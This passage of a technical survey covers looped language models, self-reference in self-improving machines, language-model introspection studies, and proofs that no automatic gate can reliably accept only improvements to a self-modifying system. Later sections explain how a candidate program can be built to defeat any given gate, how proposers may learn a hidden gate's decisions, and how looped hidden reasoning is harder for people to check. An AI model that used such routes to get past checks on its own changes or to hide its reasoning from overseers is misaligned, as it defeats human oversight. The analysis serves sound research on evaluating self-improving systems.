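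Training for other looped models works back through the loops one by one, often covering only the last few to save memory. In the example, the last loop contributes 1 to the slope, the one before it 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, so the last eight loops give 1.992 of the full 2. If a were 0.95 instead of 0.5, they would give only about a third of the full value. Using only the last few loops is accurate only when the influence of earlier loops fades quickly.

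The other way to end the loop is to let the network learn when to stop. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1 at each step and stops when these values add up to 1 (in practice, a number just below 1). The final output is an average of the outputs from all the steps, each weighted by its halting value, except that the last step gets whatever weight brings the sum to 1.

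| Step | Halting value | Total | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Training adds a "ponder cost" to the network's error. This is the sum of the number of steps and the last weight, multiplied by a coefficient. Here the sum is 4.2, so a coefficient of 0.01 gives a ponder cost of 0.042. If the coefficient is zero, nothing in the training discourages extra steps. If it is too high, the network learns to stop before it has solved the problem. According to a comparison in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), the Universal Transformer, a looped network from 2019, combined the ponder cost with the weighted average.

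Zhu and colleagues use a variant without the average. After each loop, a small gate computes the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If the first three gate outputs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the overall probabilities of stopping at those loops are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. The model stops once the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold. The totals here are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.685, so the model stops after the third loop with a threshold of 0.6 and after the second with a threshold of 0.3. Users can change the threshold without retraining the model.

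The learned gate was only slightly better than a simple rule that stops looping when the hidden state hardly changes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Zhu and colleagues' model scored about 66 per cent with a specially trained gate and an average of 2.5 loops. The simple rule came within 1 or 2 points of this at moderate numbers of loops.

### Two looped language models

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the beginning, four in a loop and two at the end. The number of passes through the loop varied at random during training and averaged about 32. With 32 passes, the model performs 132 layer computations using eight different layers.

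The first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state fed back to it, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

In the successful run, extra loops helped most on problems that take several steps. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K mathematics problems with one loop and 42 per cent with 32 loops. On SciQ, which mostly tests science facts, its score rose from 47 per cent with one loop to 92 per cent with eight, and hardly changed with more.

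Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the twin about 2 per cent. The two had the same size and training data, but the looped model used far more computation. Training it took nearly as much as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, so this comparison does not show that looping is the best use of the computation.

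Zhu and colleagues' Ouro models (2025), with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, repeat their whole stack of layers. The researchers trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, starting with eight loops and reducing the number to four after training became unstable. The smaller model matched or beat Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model on several mathematics and reasoning tests, though it scored lower on MMLU (67 against 73 per cent). These results don't separate the effect of looping from that of the training data, which were rich in mathematics and code.

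Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect better with artificial tasks. When small networks memorised invented biographies, they stored about 2 bits per weight with or without loops. In another task, networks worked out nested sums and products, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, three layers run once got 11 per cent right, and three layers run four times got 92 per cent. Twelve different layers, which need the same computation as three layers run four times, got 35 per cent, so repetition itself clearly could help on this task. Six layers run twice also got 35 per cent, so looping didn't always beat using different layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes a repeated procedure easier to learn, because the network doesn't have to learn it separately in each layer.

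### Tiny networks for grid puzzles

Much smaller looped networks attracted attention in 2025 for their results on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient, has 27 million weights. A slow module and a fast module update the hidden state in turn, and an outer loop feeds the result back in for further refinement. Sapient reported a score of 41 per cent on the public puzzles and credited the two-speed design, which it modelled on the brain.

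ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, which runs both tests, then changed parts of the system to find out which mattered.

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size cost only about 5 points.
- Allowing one refinement in the outer loop raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.
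- Learned halting was within a few points of always running 16 loops.
- Training on only the example pairs of the 400 test puzzles, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31 per cent on the public set.

Much of the loop's benefit came from using it in training. A model trained with up to 16 refinement loops but tested with a single pass scored over 15 points higher than one trained and tested with a single pass. Adding loops at test time helped less. HRM also receives a code for each puzzle instead of the puzzle's examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't seen in training. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns the specific test puzzles from their examples, which is less general than the name "reasoning model" suggests.

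In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model is one network with two layers and 7 million weights. It holds a draft answer y and a scratchpad z, which is a list of internal numbers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the network first updates z several times from the question, y and z, and then updates y from y and z. It runs this cycle up to 16 times. The model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, higher than HRM and many large language models of the time. Newer large models have since scored far higher.

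Part of that result also came from outside the loop. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 variants of each puzzle added about 11 points, and that accuracy fell to zero when the puzzle code was blank or random. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training even this small network took more than 48 hours on four H100 processors.

### Do the gains survive equal compute?

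Looping makes ordinary language models worse than unlooped ones that use the same compute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compared models that all perform 20 layer computations per token. One has 20 different layers, and another has two layers at each end and four in the middle that run four times. The looped models predicted text worse at every training budget, and the gap grew with the number of loops.

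Researchers estimated from 116 training runs that looping a block r times is worth r^0.46 different blocks. The exponent would be 1 if repeated layers were as good as new ones and 0 if repetition were useless. A model with 410 million weights and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a different formula to a similar design, using nearly 600 runs. The table shows what a looped block is worth under each formula, as a multiple of the same block run once.

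| Loops | Computation in the block | Worth, by Schwethelm and colleagues | Worth, by Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The formulas differ on the second loop, but in both, the computation needed for further loops soon outgrows their worth. In the second formula, that worth can never exceed about 3.0, no matter how many times the block runs. Xiong and colleagues therefore find that an ordinary model makes the best use of a training budget if its size is unrestricted, and that two loops are best for a looped model. One of their two-loop models slightly outperformed the best ordinary model while using 27 per cent fewer weights and 8 per cent more computation.

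Looping is useful when memory for weights is scarce. *Parcae* (2026) and Xiong and colleagues both find that, for a model of fixed size, the best number of loops grows with the training budget. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds the delay of a full pass and, in standard software, its own entries in the KV cache, which take up memory. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's entries while their model wrote its answer, its score on GSM8K was almost unchanged. Keeping only the first loop's entries reduced the score from 79 to 19 per cent.

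The most favourable evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. These contain many small sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few for each token, so developers can add weights without adding much computation. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped models with experts did slightly better than ordinary models without them, but worse than unlooped models with experts.

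*SMELT* (2026) reports that looped models have an advantage even over unlooped models with experts. Its recipe runs the middle half of the layers twice, makes the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and adds experts to restore the lost weights. Computation per token, total weights and cache size stay nearly the same. On models with up to 54 billion weights, the recipe reduced the training computation needed to reach a given error by between 6.8 and 18.0 per cent, with the largest gains on code. This saving can't be attributed to looping alone, because the looped models also differ in width, number of experts and attention settings. Comparisons based on weights alone suggest far larger savings.

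These studies mostly measure how well models predict text, so they may understate any benefit for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematics word problems and simple reasoning tasks, but they leave the question open. Their models may have been too small to show a difference.

### More loops than in training

Running Ouro's loop for longer improves its answers only up to about four loops, the number used in training, which suggests that further loops don't keep improving the state. The table gives percentage scores for the 2.6-billion-parameter version. The MMLU scores are for the base model, and the scores on the two mathematics tests are for the version trained to write out its reasoning.

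| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 68 | 69 | 41 |
| 3 | 74 | 76 | 51 |
| 4 | 75 | 76 | 50 |
| 6 | 74 | 69 | 46 |
| 8 | 72 | 39 | 24 |

The damage is slight on multiple-choice questions and severe on long solutions. One probable reason is that a long solution contains thousands of tokens, so a small loss of quality in each has many chances to cause an error.

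When Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller Ouro model whether pairs of questions had the same meaning, its answers hardly changed from one loop to the next after the fourth. The researchers suggest that the answers approach a fixed point. The model's accuracy on MMLU still fell from 67 to 64 per cent between four and eight loops. However, both Ouro models' responses to harmful requests became less harmful beyond four loops.

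Huginn tolerates more loops. A version that averaged the weights from several points in training scored 47 per cent on GSM8K with 64 loops, twice the average number used in training. Training with a random number of loops probably helps, because it stops the network from relying on one fixed number, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Parcae* finds that the benefit of extra loops at test time levels off along a predictable curve.

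### What hidden reasoning costs in readability

People can check a written chain of thought, even if it doesn't always reveal what determined the answer. A loop moves some of the reasoning into lists of numbers. Geiping and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some kinds of reasoning, such as spatial thinking, are hard to put into words. They also observed regular patterns, such as states that circle during numerical problems instead of settling. But a reader can't tell from these patterns which argument the model is following or where it went wrong.

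Zhu and colleagues argue that looped reasoning can be more faithful than written reasoning, meaning that it has more influence on the answer. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, a simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote out its reasoning, so the written reasoning seemed to have little effect on the answer. By contrast, Ouro's answers changed between loops, and on 1,000 of the question pairs, its answers after the second and fourth loops matched only 36 per cent of the time.

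This is good evidence that the later loops affect the answer, but weaker evidence that people can follow the reasoning. The question has only two possible answers, so a coin toss would match the final answer about half the time. The early output was therefore not a rough draft of the final answer, and may simply have favoured one of the two. Reading the answer after each loop also doesn't reveal the reasons for it.

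Zhu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires the stricter test of altering an intermediate state and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. They write that they could not do this and used the changes between loops instead. Researchers have altered hidden states in ordinary models, for example to reduce repetition, so the same kind of test may be possible for looped models.

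## Is self-reference necessary for advanced capability?

Repeating a network's layers lets it compute for more steps but doesn't give it a description of itself. Several researchers have argued that machines need such a description to get past a certain level of capability. Programs that read, simulate and rewrite themselves can exist. But the proof that a self-improving system must be such a program applies only if the system must be able to change every part of itself without outside help. Nobody has shown that self-reference makes improvement faster in general. Current language models have only patchy knowledge of themselves.

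### Machines that build other machines

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Factory machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as themselves and, over many generations, more complex ones. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complex. He had no exact measure of complexity, which he described as "the potentiality to do things" (quoted by Zhang and colleagues).

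Von Neumann linked this threshold to self-reproduction. His design reproduces in three steps, using a constructor that builds any machine from its description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a tape that describes the other three parts.

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
2. The constructor follows the instructions on one copy and assembles a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts.
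3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine both follows the tape as instructions and copies it, just as a quine uses its stored text in two ways, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. The design also allows evolution. If the tape describes an additional part, a random change to that description alters the part in all later generations. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

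This shows that a machine with a self-description can avoid degeneration, but it doesn't show that complexity requires a self-description. If someone supplied the right tape, the constructor alone could build a machine far more complex than itself. Self-reproduction also doesn't require a universal constructor. In 1984, Christopher Langton described much simpler loops that reproduce themselves but can't build arbitrary machines.

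### Hofstadter's strange loop

Douglas Hofstadter gave self-reference a different role in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). His "strange loop" seems to move only upwards through several levels, yet it returns to where it began. In M. C. Escher's *Drawing Hands*, each hand draws the other. Going from a drawn hand to the hand that drew it is a step up, but two such steps lead back to the first hand. Gödel's theorem contains such a loop because a sentence about numbers can also describe proofs, including proofs of itself.

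Hofstadter argues that the self arises in a similar way. A brain sorts its experience into symbols, by which he means groups of neurons that stand for things in the world. As the set of symbols grows richer, it comes to include one for the person having the experiences. A newborn has no "I" and develops one gradually. A camera pointed at its own screen also forms a loop, but it only passes light around without sorting it into categories, so in the terms used here it has feedback without strict self-reference.

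He also claims that meaning can have a kind of causal power, since someone who understands a Gödel sentence can tell whether it is true without working through a proof. Theodor Nenu questioned this in 2022 using sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's theorem makes such a sentence provable under the usual definition of provability, but the theory can refute it under some unusual definitions, so the sentence's apparent meaning does not settle whether it is true.

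Even if Hofstadter is right, his account explains what a self is, not what makes a system good at solving problems. To argue that capability requires a strange loop, one would also have to show what a system can do with its self-description.

### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any of its software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program uses its self-description to construct that proof.

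1. A utility function defines what counts as success. Typically, this is the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life. Searching for proofs uses time that could have earned rewards, so the function also takes account of the cost of the search.
2. A list of axioms describes the hardware, the rewards, the utility function, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the text of the initial program. The program can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself.
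3. The initial program has two parts. A problem solver, which may be quite poor, deals with the environment, and a proof searcher looks for improvements.
4. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each can also propose a rewrite, in the form of another program called a switchprog.
5. The searcher looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. For a stated time t, it has the form: utility if the switchprog takes over at t > utility if the present program continues.
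6. If the searcher finds a proof before time t, the switchprog takes over at t. It may replace the problem solver, the axioms and even the proof searcher, but not parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the alternative, keeping the present program, includes continuing to search for better rewrites. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. A proposed rewrite would raise its reward to 2 per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching is worth 2,000. If the searcher would find a rewrite worth 3 per step after another 100 steps, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. If finding the better rewrite would take 600 steps, waiting is worth only 600 + 400 × 3 = 1,800, and the machine should switch at once.

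The result is not necessarily the best possible program, because the comparison covers only what the present searcher would have found. A mediocre rewrite can therefore be optimal for a machine with a poor searcher. The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true of the machine and its environment. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still imply false theorems, for instance if they describe the hardware wrongly.

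The proof searcher is optimal in a much weaker sense. It gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that depends on the program's length. With 100 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions gets 1/100¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take about 10²³ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about three million years. In Schmidhuber's theorem, this delay counts as a constant factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof.

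The searcher could shorten the delay by improving itself. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the short time the change takes. Other improvements may have no proof, or none that the machine can find in time, so it has to ignore them. A proof of the target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that a switch would lead to. If those rewrites depend on further proofs, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

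### A threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues combine von Neumann's threshold with the Gödel machine. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with a program capable of introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operation closely enough to find and correct its faults. They expect systems below the threshold to accumulate errors and stop improving.

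Their program consists of three procedures, each of which must always finish.

- The simulator f_T takes a program x, runs it for at most T steps and records what happens.
- The evaluator V examines the record and gives a verdict, such as a score.
- The modifier M uses the verdict and the text of x to write a new version of x.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program operate on its own text, so it can simulate itself, evaluate the result and write a successor that does the same. A time limit T keeps the program from getting stuck in endless nested simulations of itself.

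This argument contains three separate claims: that such programs can exist, that sustained self-improvement requires them, and that they are useful. The evidence is strongest for the first.

#### Can such programs exist?

A program can output a modified version of itself, although the main equation in the paper doesn't quite establish this. Let g stand for the three procedures applied in order, so that g(x) is the modified version of x. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to find a program ω that computes the same function as g(ω). Taken literally, this means that ω behaves the same before and after the modification, so it hasn't improved. They instead need a program ω that outputs g(ω), as their appendix defines it. The second form of Kleene's theorem provides one, because it lets a program use its own number in any computation.

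The time limit also restricts what the program can learn about itself. Suppose it begins by simulating itself for a million steps. The simulated copy is the same program, so it too begins by simulating itself for a million steps. If simulating one step takes at least one step, the copy runs out of time before it evaluates or modifies anything, so the program can't observe how it improves itself. It would learn more by simulating only the part of itself that solves ordinary problems.

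#### Does self-improvement require them?

Zhang and colleagues prove a necessity theorem for systems capable of what they call complete directed self-modification. Such a system can write any content into any part of its own code, leave the rest unchanged, and keep this ability afterwards. The theorem has two main assumptions. Self-containment means that nobody supplies the system with its own code. Directedness means that the system itself computes each change, although it may use outside information such as a reward.

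1. Consider the edit that changes nothing. To carry it out, the system has to write a successor identical to itself, so it must be able to produce its whole text.
2. As with a quine, the text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts.
3. The system must therefore store a description in some other form and have a component that expands it into the full text. This is the structure of von Neumann's machine.

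The definition is too strong. A system that can write anything anywhere can overwrite its own editor with nonsense, and then it can't edit anything. The definition needs an exception for such changes, because otherwise no system could meet it. Step 1 also assumes that each edit writes out a whole new program. But a program that changes its code in place can alter one line without reproducing the others, and making the empty edit then means doing nothing.

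Even with these points fixed, the theorem is weaker than the conjecture. It shows that the system needs a description of itself and a way to expand that description, but not that it has to simulate or evaluate itself. The theorem also covers only systems that can change every part of themselves, and a system that can rewrite only its problem solver may still improve a great deal.

The two assumptions exclude practical ways of improving. On an ordinary computer, a program can open its own source file, so an agent can edit its code without storing a second description of it. Zhang and colleagues count this as outside help, so they consider the agent less than fully autonomous. Their definition of autonomy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the agent will stop improving.

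They also place blind changes below the threshold and compare them to the degeneration that von Neumann described. However, von Neumann's machines evolve through random changes to their tapes. The machines contain a self-description but do not use it to choose their improvements. The environment then selects the changes that work.

#### Are they useful?

Zhang and colleagues prove that their program can eventually turn itself into any other program. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order of length. Once the modifier has stored the desired text, one last step installs it. Reaching a particular program of 1,000 bits could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁰¹, and most of the reachable programs are useless. The theorem therefore shows that the program can change any part of itself, but doesn't show that the changes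 are good.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that whether the program improves depends on the evaluator and the modifier. They show that replacing the evaluator with a proof checker and the modifier with a proof searcher lets their design match the Gödel machine's sequence of rewrites, with the same guarantee of optimality. The guarantee then comes from the proofs. The self-simulation supplies the record the checker reads, but it would not improve a bad criterion.

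They also cite evidence that current self-improvement stalls, including the self-correction failures and model collapse described earlier. These results fit their conjecture, but a lack of external feedback is a simpler explanation that fits at least as well. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, and its success did not depend on simulating its own workings. An introspective system would still need a way to check whether its answers are correct.

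As preliminary evidence, they also cite Bae's early finding that paradoxes disrupt attention, which largely disappeared in the later tests described above.

### Self-editing adds no new computable tasks

A different argument shows a limit on what self-reference can achieve, however well a system uses it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent that can rewrite all its code and consult a fixed outside resource A, such as a database or a teacher. A task is a yes-or-no question for every possible input, and it is computable from A if some program that can consult A always finishes with the right answer. Lu shows that self-editing never extends the set of tasks computable from A.

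1. At any moment, a finite text can describe the agent's whole state, including its problem solver, its memory, its evaluator and the code that makes improvements.
2. Every change to this state, even a rewrite of the improving code, is a computation that may consult A.
3. One fixed program can simulate these changes in order and return the agent's final answer.
4. If the agent always finishes with the right answer, so does the fixed program. The task was therefore computable from A before the agent changed anything.

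A fixed program can compute anything a self-editing program can, so self-editing is never necessary to compute something. For example, an agent can't solve the halting problem by rewriting itself. But in the proof, the fixed program works by simulating the self-editing one, so the result doesn't show that improvement is possible without anything resembling self-editing.

The argument works only if the agent computes its own rewrites. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is right. The hard part is choosing between them, and someone who always chooses correctly for the agent may supply information that the agent could not have computed. Lu therefore counts every external source of answers as a resource. A new resource can make new tasks possible without any change to the agent's code, because the agent can pass on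 the answers it receives. A fixed, finite file of training data can't make new tasks possible in this way, because a programmer could build the whole file into an ordinary program.

The theorem doesn't account for speed. Suppose one program needs 10¹⁸ steps to solve a problem and another needs a million. At a billion steps per second, the first takes about 30 years and the second takes a millisecond, but both solve the same computable task. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, and so can keep getting faster on a growing range of questions without leaving its original class of tasks. Lu stresses that the theorem sets no limit on the size or rate of practical gains. It therefore doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who claim that introspection sustains improvement, not that it makes uncomputable tasks computable.

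A small experiment by Lu shows that self-revision can help without being the best method. A learner had to identify a hidden rule about 12-bit strings by asking a teacher about individual strings. In each of six rounds, a query program chose the order of the questions. After the third round, different strings became the most common. For the last three rounds, the table gives the average share of inputs whose answers the learner could be certain of before it had finished asking.

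| Query program | Share of answers settled |
|---|---|
| Unchanged since before the first round | 9% |
| Revised from round to round | 50% |
| Fixed rule that picks the best next question from current examples | 53% |

The revised program recovered well from the change, but the fixed rule did slightly better and took about a ninth of the time. Before the change, all three had equal coverage, even though the revising program had accepted edits that improved its own score. The rule for generating edits never changed, so the experiment did not test whether a system can get better at improving itself.

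### Can language models predict their own behaviour?

A language model can use self-knowledge to improve itself only if it has some. A correct statement such as "I am bad at long multiplication" does not prove that it has any, because the model may have read this about language models in general. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning that a model knows something about itself that another model with the same outside information does not.

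Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own answers. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then gave it the list in a separate conversation and compared its actual answer with the prediction.

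Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of that behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, so about half of its predictions were still wrong.

Training alone could explain this increase, since a model might learn patterns in its behaviour as an outside observer would. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama 70B's behaviour as Llama 70B had been trained on. Llama 70B still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The researchers also changed a trained model's behaviour without retraining its predictions, and the predictions followed the new behaviour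 instead of the old.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally compute the answer it would give and then report a property of that answer. People do something similar when they predict a reply by imagining the question. This access is useful, but it doesn't require the model to have a description of how it works. It is also less than the introspection in Zhang and colleagues' theory, which involves finding faults in one's own operation.

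Other tests have found no privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, then compared their judgements with the probabilities that they and other models assigned to the same sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study covered 21 models and found that agreement depended on how similar two models were in general.

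Similarity might also explain part of the result from Binder and colleagues. GPT-4o resembles Llama 70B less than Llama 70B resembles itself, so Llama 70B is better equipped to predict its own answers. Whether this counts as introspection or only as an advantage of similarity depends on the definition of introspection.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied a stricter test to sampling temperature. A model wrote a sentence at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, then judged whether the temperature had been low or high. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. Zhang and colleagues report that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of another model. Temperature is an unusual target because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only from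 how improbable the chosen words are. We might expect a model to notice this best in its own text, but a failure here doesn't rule out access to other internal states.

Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiments used concept injection, in which researchers add the pattern of activity associated with a concept to a model's hidden states and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. If the model names the concept before writing anything that gives it away, it can't have inferred the answer from its own text. The test also needs trials without an injection, because a model that always claimed to notice something would appear to detect every injection. Zhang and colleagues note that the results depend strongly on the prompt and on the layer where the concept is injected. They also cite a study in which models learned to detect injections but still could not resist their influence.

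The positive results cover a narrow range of abilities. Zhang and colleagues mention models that could describe tendencies acquired in training, such as a preference for risk. But they also cite work in which models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

A full self-description is much further away. At one token per weight, a description of a model with 7 billion weights would fill a million-token context window 7,000 times. Zhang and colleagues accept that a shorter description might be enough, but it could leave out details that a modification depends on.

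These experiments measured self-knowledge, not self-improvement. The models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behavior still had trouble predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories. They also did no better on related tests of self-awareness or when they had to coordinate with copies of themselves.

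## Can an automatic check keep a self-modifying system on course?

A system that can't predict its own behaviour can still try out changes and keep those that work. An automatic procedure, called a gate, accepts or rejects each proposed change. No gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else if it has to handle all possible programs. If running time and the number of proposals are limited, a gate can be exactly right about a measured score, but that score may rise while the system's real quality falls. In practice, the measurements are also noisy. A recent design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets evaluators improve along with the agents they judge, but it still needs a fixed set of independent judgements.

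### No gate is both sound and complete

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program and write J(p) for the true score of program p. A program q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). J may be impossible to compute, for instance if it depends on how a program behaves on every possible input. A gate V receives p and q and must always answer "accept" or "reject". The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

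A gate can easily have either property alone, by rejecting everything or by accepting everything, but no gate has both, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if program p eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that V is a sound and complete gate.
2. Let the current program p output 0, so that J(p) = 0.
3. Let the candidate q run V on the pair p and q. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. Kleene's recursion theorem allows q to use its own text in this way, and q always finishes because V does.
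4. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0. V has accepted a change that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1. V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The proof also works for other scores, such as the average reward an agent earns in a simulated environment. The score must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and at least one program must score higher than another. If all programs had the same score, a gate that rejected everything would be both sound and complete.

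This theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, because for a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is a property of what the candidate computes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2012 work by Wiedermann for the same point about self-modification. The newer proof also shows how to build, for any given gate, a candidate that defeats it. The gate fails even if it is designed to check exactly the right score, whereas the usual explanation of why systems exploit their evaluators is that the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

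### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A program could search a list of proposals for one improvement instead of judging every candidate. Such a searcher receives p and the code of the program that generates the proposals. It must return an improvement if the list contains one and must never return anything else. Moser and colleagues show that such a searcher fails when given a generator that first proposes a candidate q and then proposes p for ever. Candidate q runs the searcher on this very generator. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise q outputs 1, so the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

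Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the gate flips coins and only has to be right with a probability of at least 2/3. Because it always finishes, there are only finitely many possible sequences of flips for any given p and q. An ordinary program can try them all and accept q if the gate would accept it with a probability of at least 1/2. With three flips, for example, there are eight sequences. If six lead to acceptance, the gate accepts with a probability of 75 per cent, so q must be an improvement. The program would then be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which cannot exist.

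Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate that defeats the gate. But that candidate still exists, so the gate is not both sound and complete. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past ones.

A proposer can defeat the gate by accident, without using any information about it. For any program x, let the candidate for x run x and then output 1. If the current program scores 0, this candidate is an improvement exactly when x halts. A gate that classified all such candidates correctly would solve the halting problem, so every gate misclassifies some of them. These candidates need not refer to the gate, so self-reference makes failures easy to construct but is not required for them.

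A gate that relies on a person's decision is not a program in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem doesn't settle whether people would judge every change correctly.

### Gates that require a proof

An automatic check can require every proposed change to come with a proof that it is an improvement. Verifying a proof always finishes, and if the proof rules prove only true statements, the check never accepts a change that isn't an improvement. The Gödel machine uses this kind of check.

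Such a gate can't accept every true improvement. We could list everything it would ever accept by going through all possible texts and checking which are valid proofs. If this list contained every true improvement, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program x, the current program could be one that runs x and then outputs 1, and the replacement q could be one that only outputs 1. Then q is an improvement exactly when x runs forever, so we could find out whether x halts by running it while checking the list for q. The gate misses infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the list and reach the same contradiction.

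This limit is separate from the one Löb's theorem imposes on an agent whose successor will act on proofs of its own, because the gate misses improvements even if no successor ever proves anything.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

A gate can be both sound and complete for a score with a time limit. Let a program's timed score be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher runs the current program for up to T steps to find its timed score. It then does the same for each of the first B proposals, allowing a fixed number of steps to generate each one, and returns the first proposal with a higher score. If T is 1,000, B is 10 and each proposal may take 500 steps to generate, the simulated runs take at most 1,000 + 10 × (500 + 1,000) = 16,000 steps in total. If the generator keeps to its limit, the searcher finds a proposal with a higher timed score whenever there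 is one among the ten.

The self-referential candidate no longer causes a contradiction, because it has to run the searcher before it outputs anything. The searcher simulates each candidate for up to T steps, so its own running time is longer than T. The candidate therefore runs out of time and gets a timed score of 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it based on that score. Without a time limit, the candidate would finish running the searcher and output 1 because it had not been picked, so the searcher would be wrong about its true score.

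The limits can differ between programs, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in a simulated environment, under further assumptions. For example, the agent must have a finite number of possible actions and a limit on its computation at each step, and the probabilities and rewards must be exact fractions.

### A score that rises while quality falls

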